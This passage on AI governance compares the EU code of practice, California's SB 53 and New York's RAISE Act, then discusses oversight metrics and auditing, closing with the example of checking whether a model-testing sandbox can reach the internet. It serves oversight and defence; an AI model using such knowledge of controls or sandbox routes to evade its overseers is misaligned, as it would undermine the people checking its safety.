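The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a structured analysis. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must write risk scenarios, use them to model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art", but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which methods qualify, and experts don't agree on which do.

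A developer could use loss scenarios from an STPA as the code's risk scenarios and to support the modelling. It would still have to estimate probability, but the code accepts qualitative estimates as well as numbers. A developer that shares Leveson's doubts could therefore comply without inventing a precise figure.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a framework for severe harms.

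| Instrument | Analysis required | Disclosure required |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Scenarios, modelling and an estimate for each systemic risk, by methods the developer chooses | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53, California | An assessment of catastrophic risk, by a method the developer chooses | Published framework, incident reports, and regular summaries to the state of risk from internal use |
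| RAISE Act, New York | A framework that addresses severe harms | Published framework and incident reports |

An outsider can use a published framework to check whether a developer has named someone who may pause a model, but not whether controls are weakening. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that regulators also collect figures such as the time from a warning to a stop, the number and age of exceptions to security rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. They recommend publishing totals and giving the full records to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

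An audit is useful only if the auditor challenges the right assumptions. Boeing's authorised representatives and engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the 787's safety assessment several times without noticing how little evidence supported its assumptions about the battery. The NTSB concluded that reviewers should concentrate on the assumptions that would be most dangerous if they were wrong. At an AI company that tests its models' hacking skills, one such assumption is that the test environment has no route to the outside world. An auditor could begin by trying to reach the internet from inside it.
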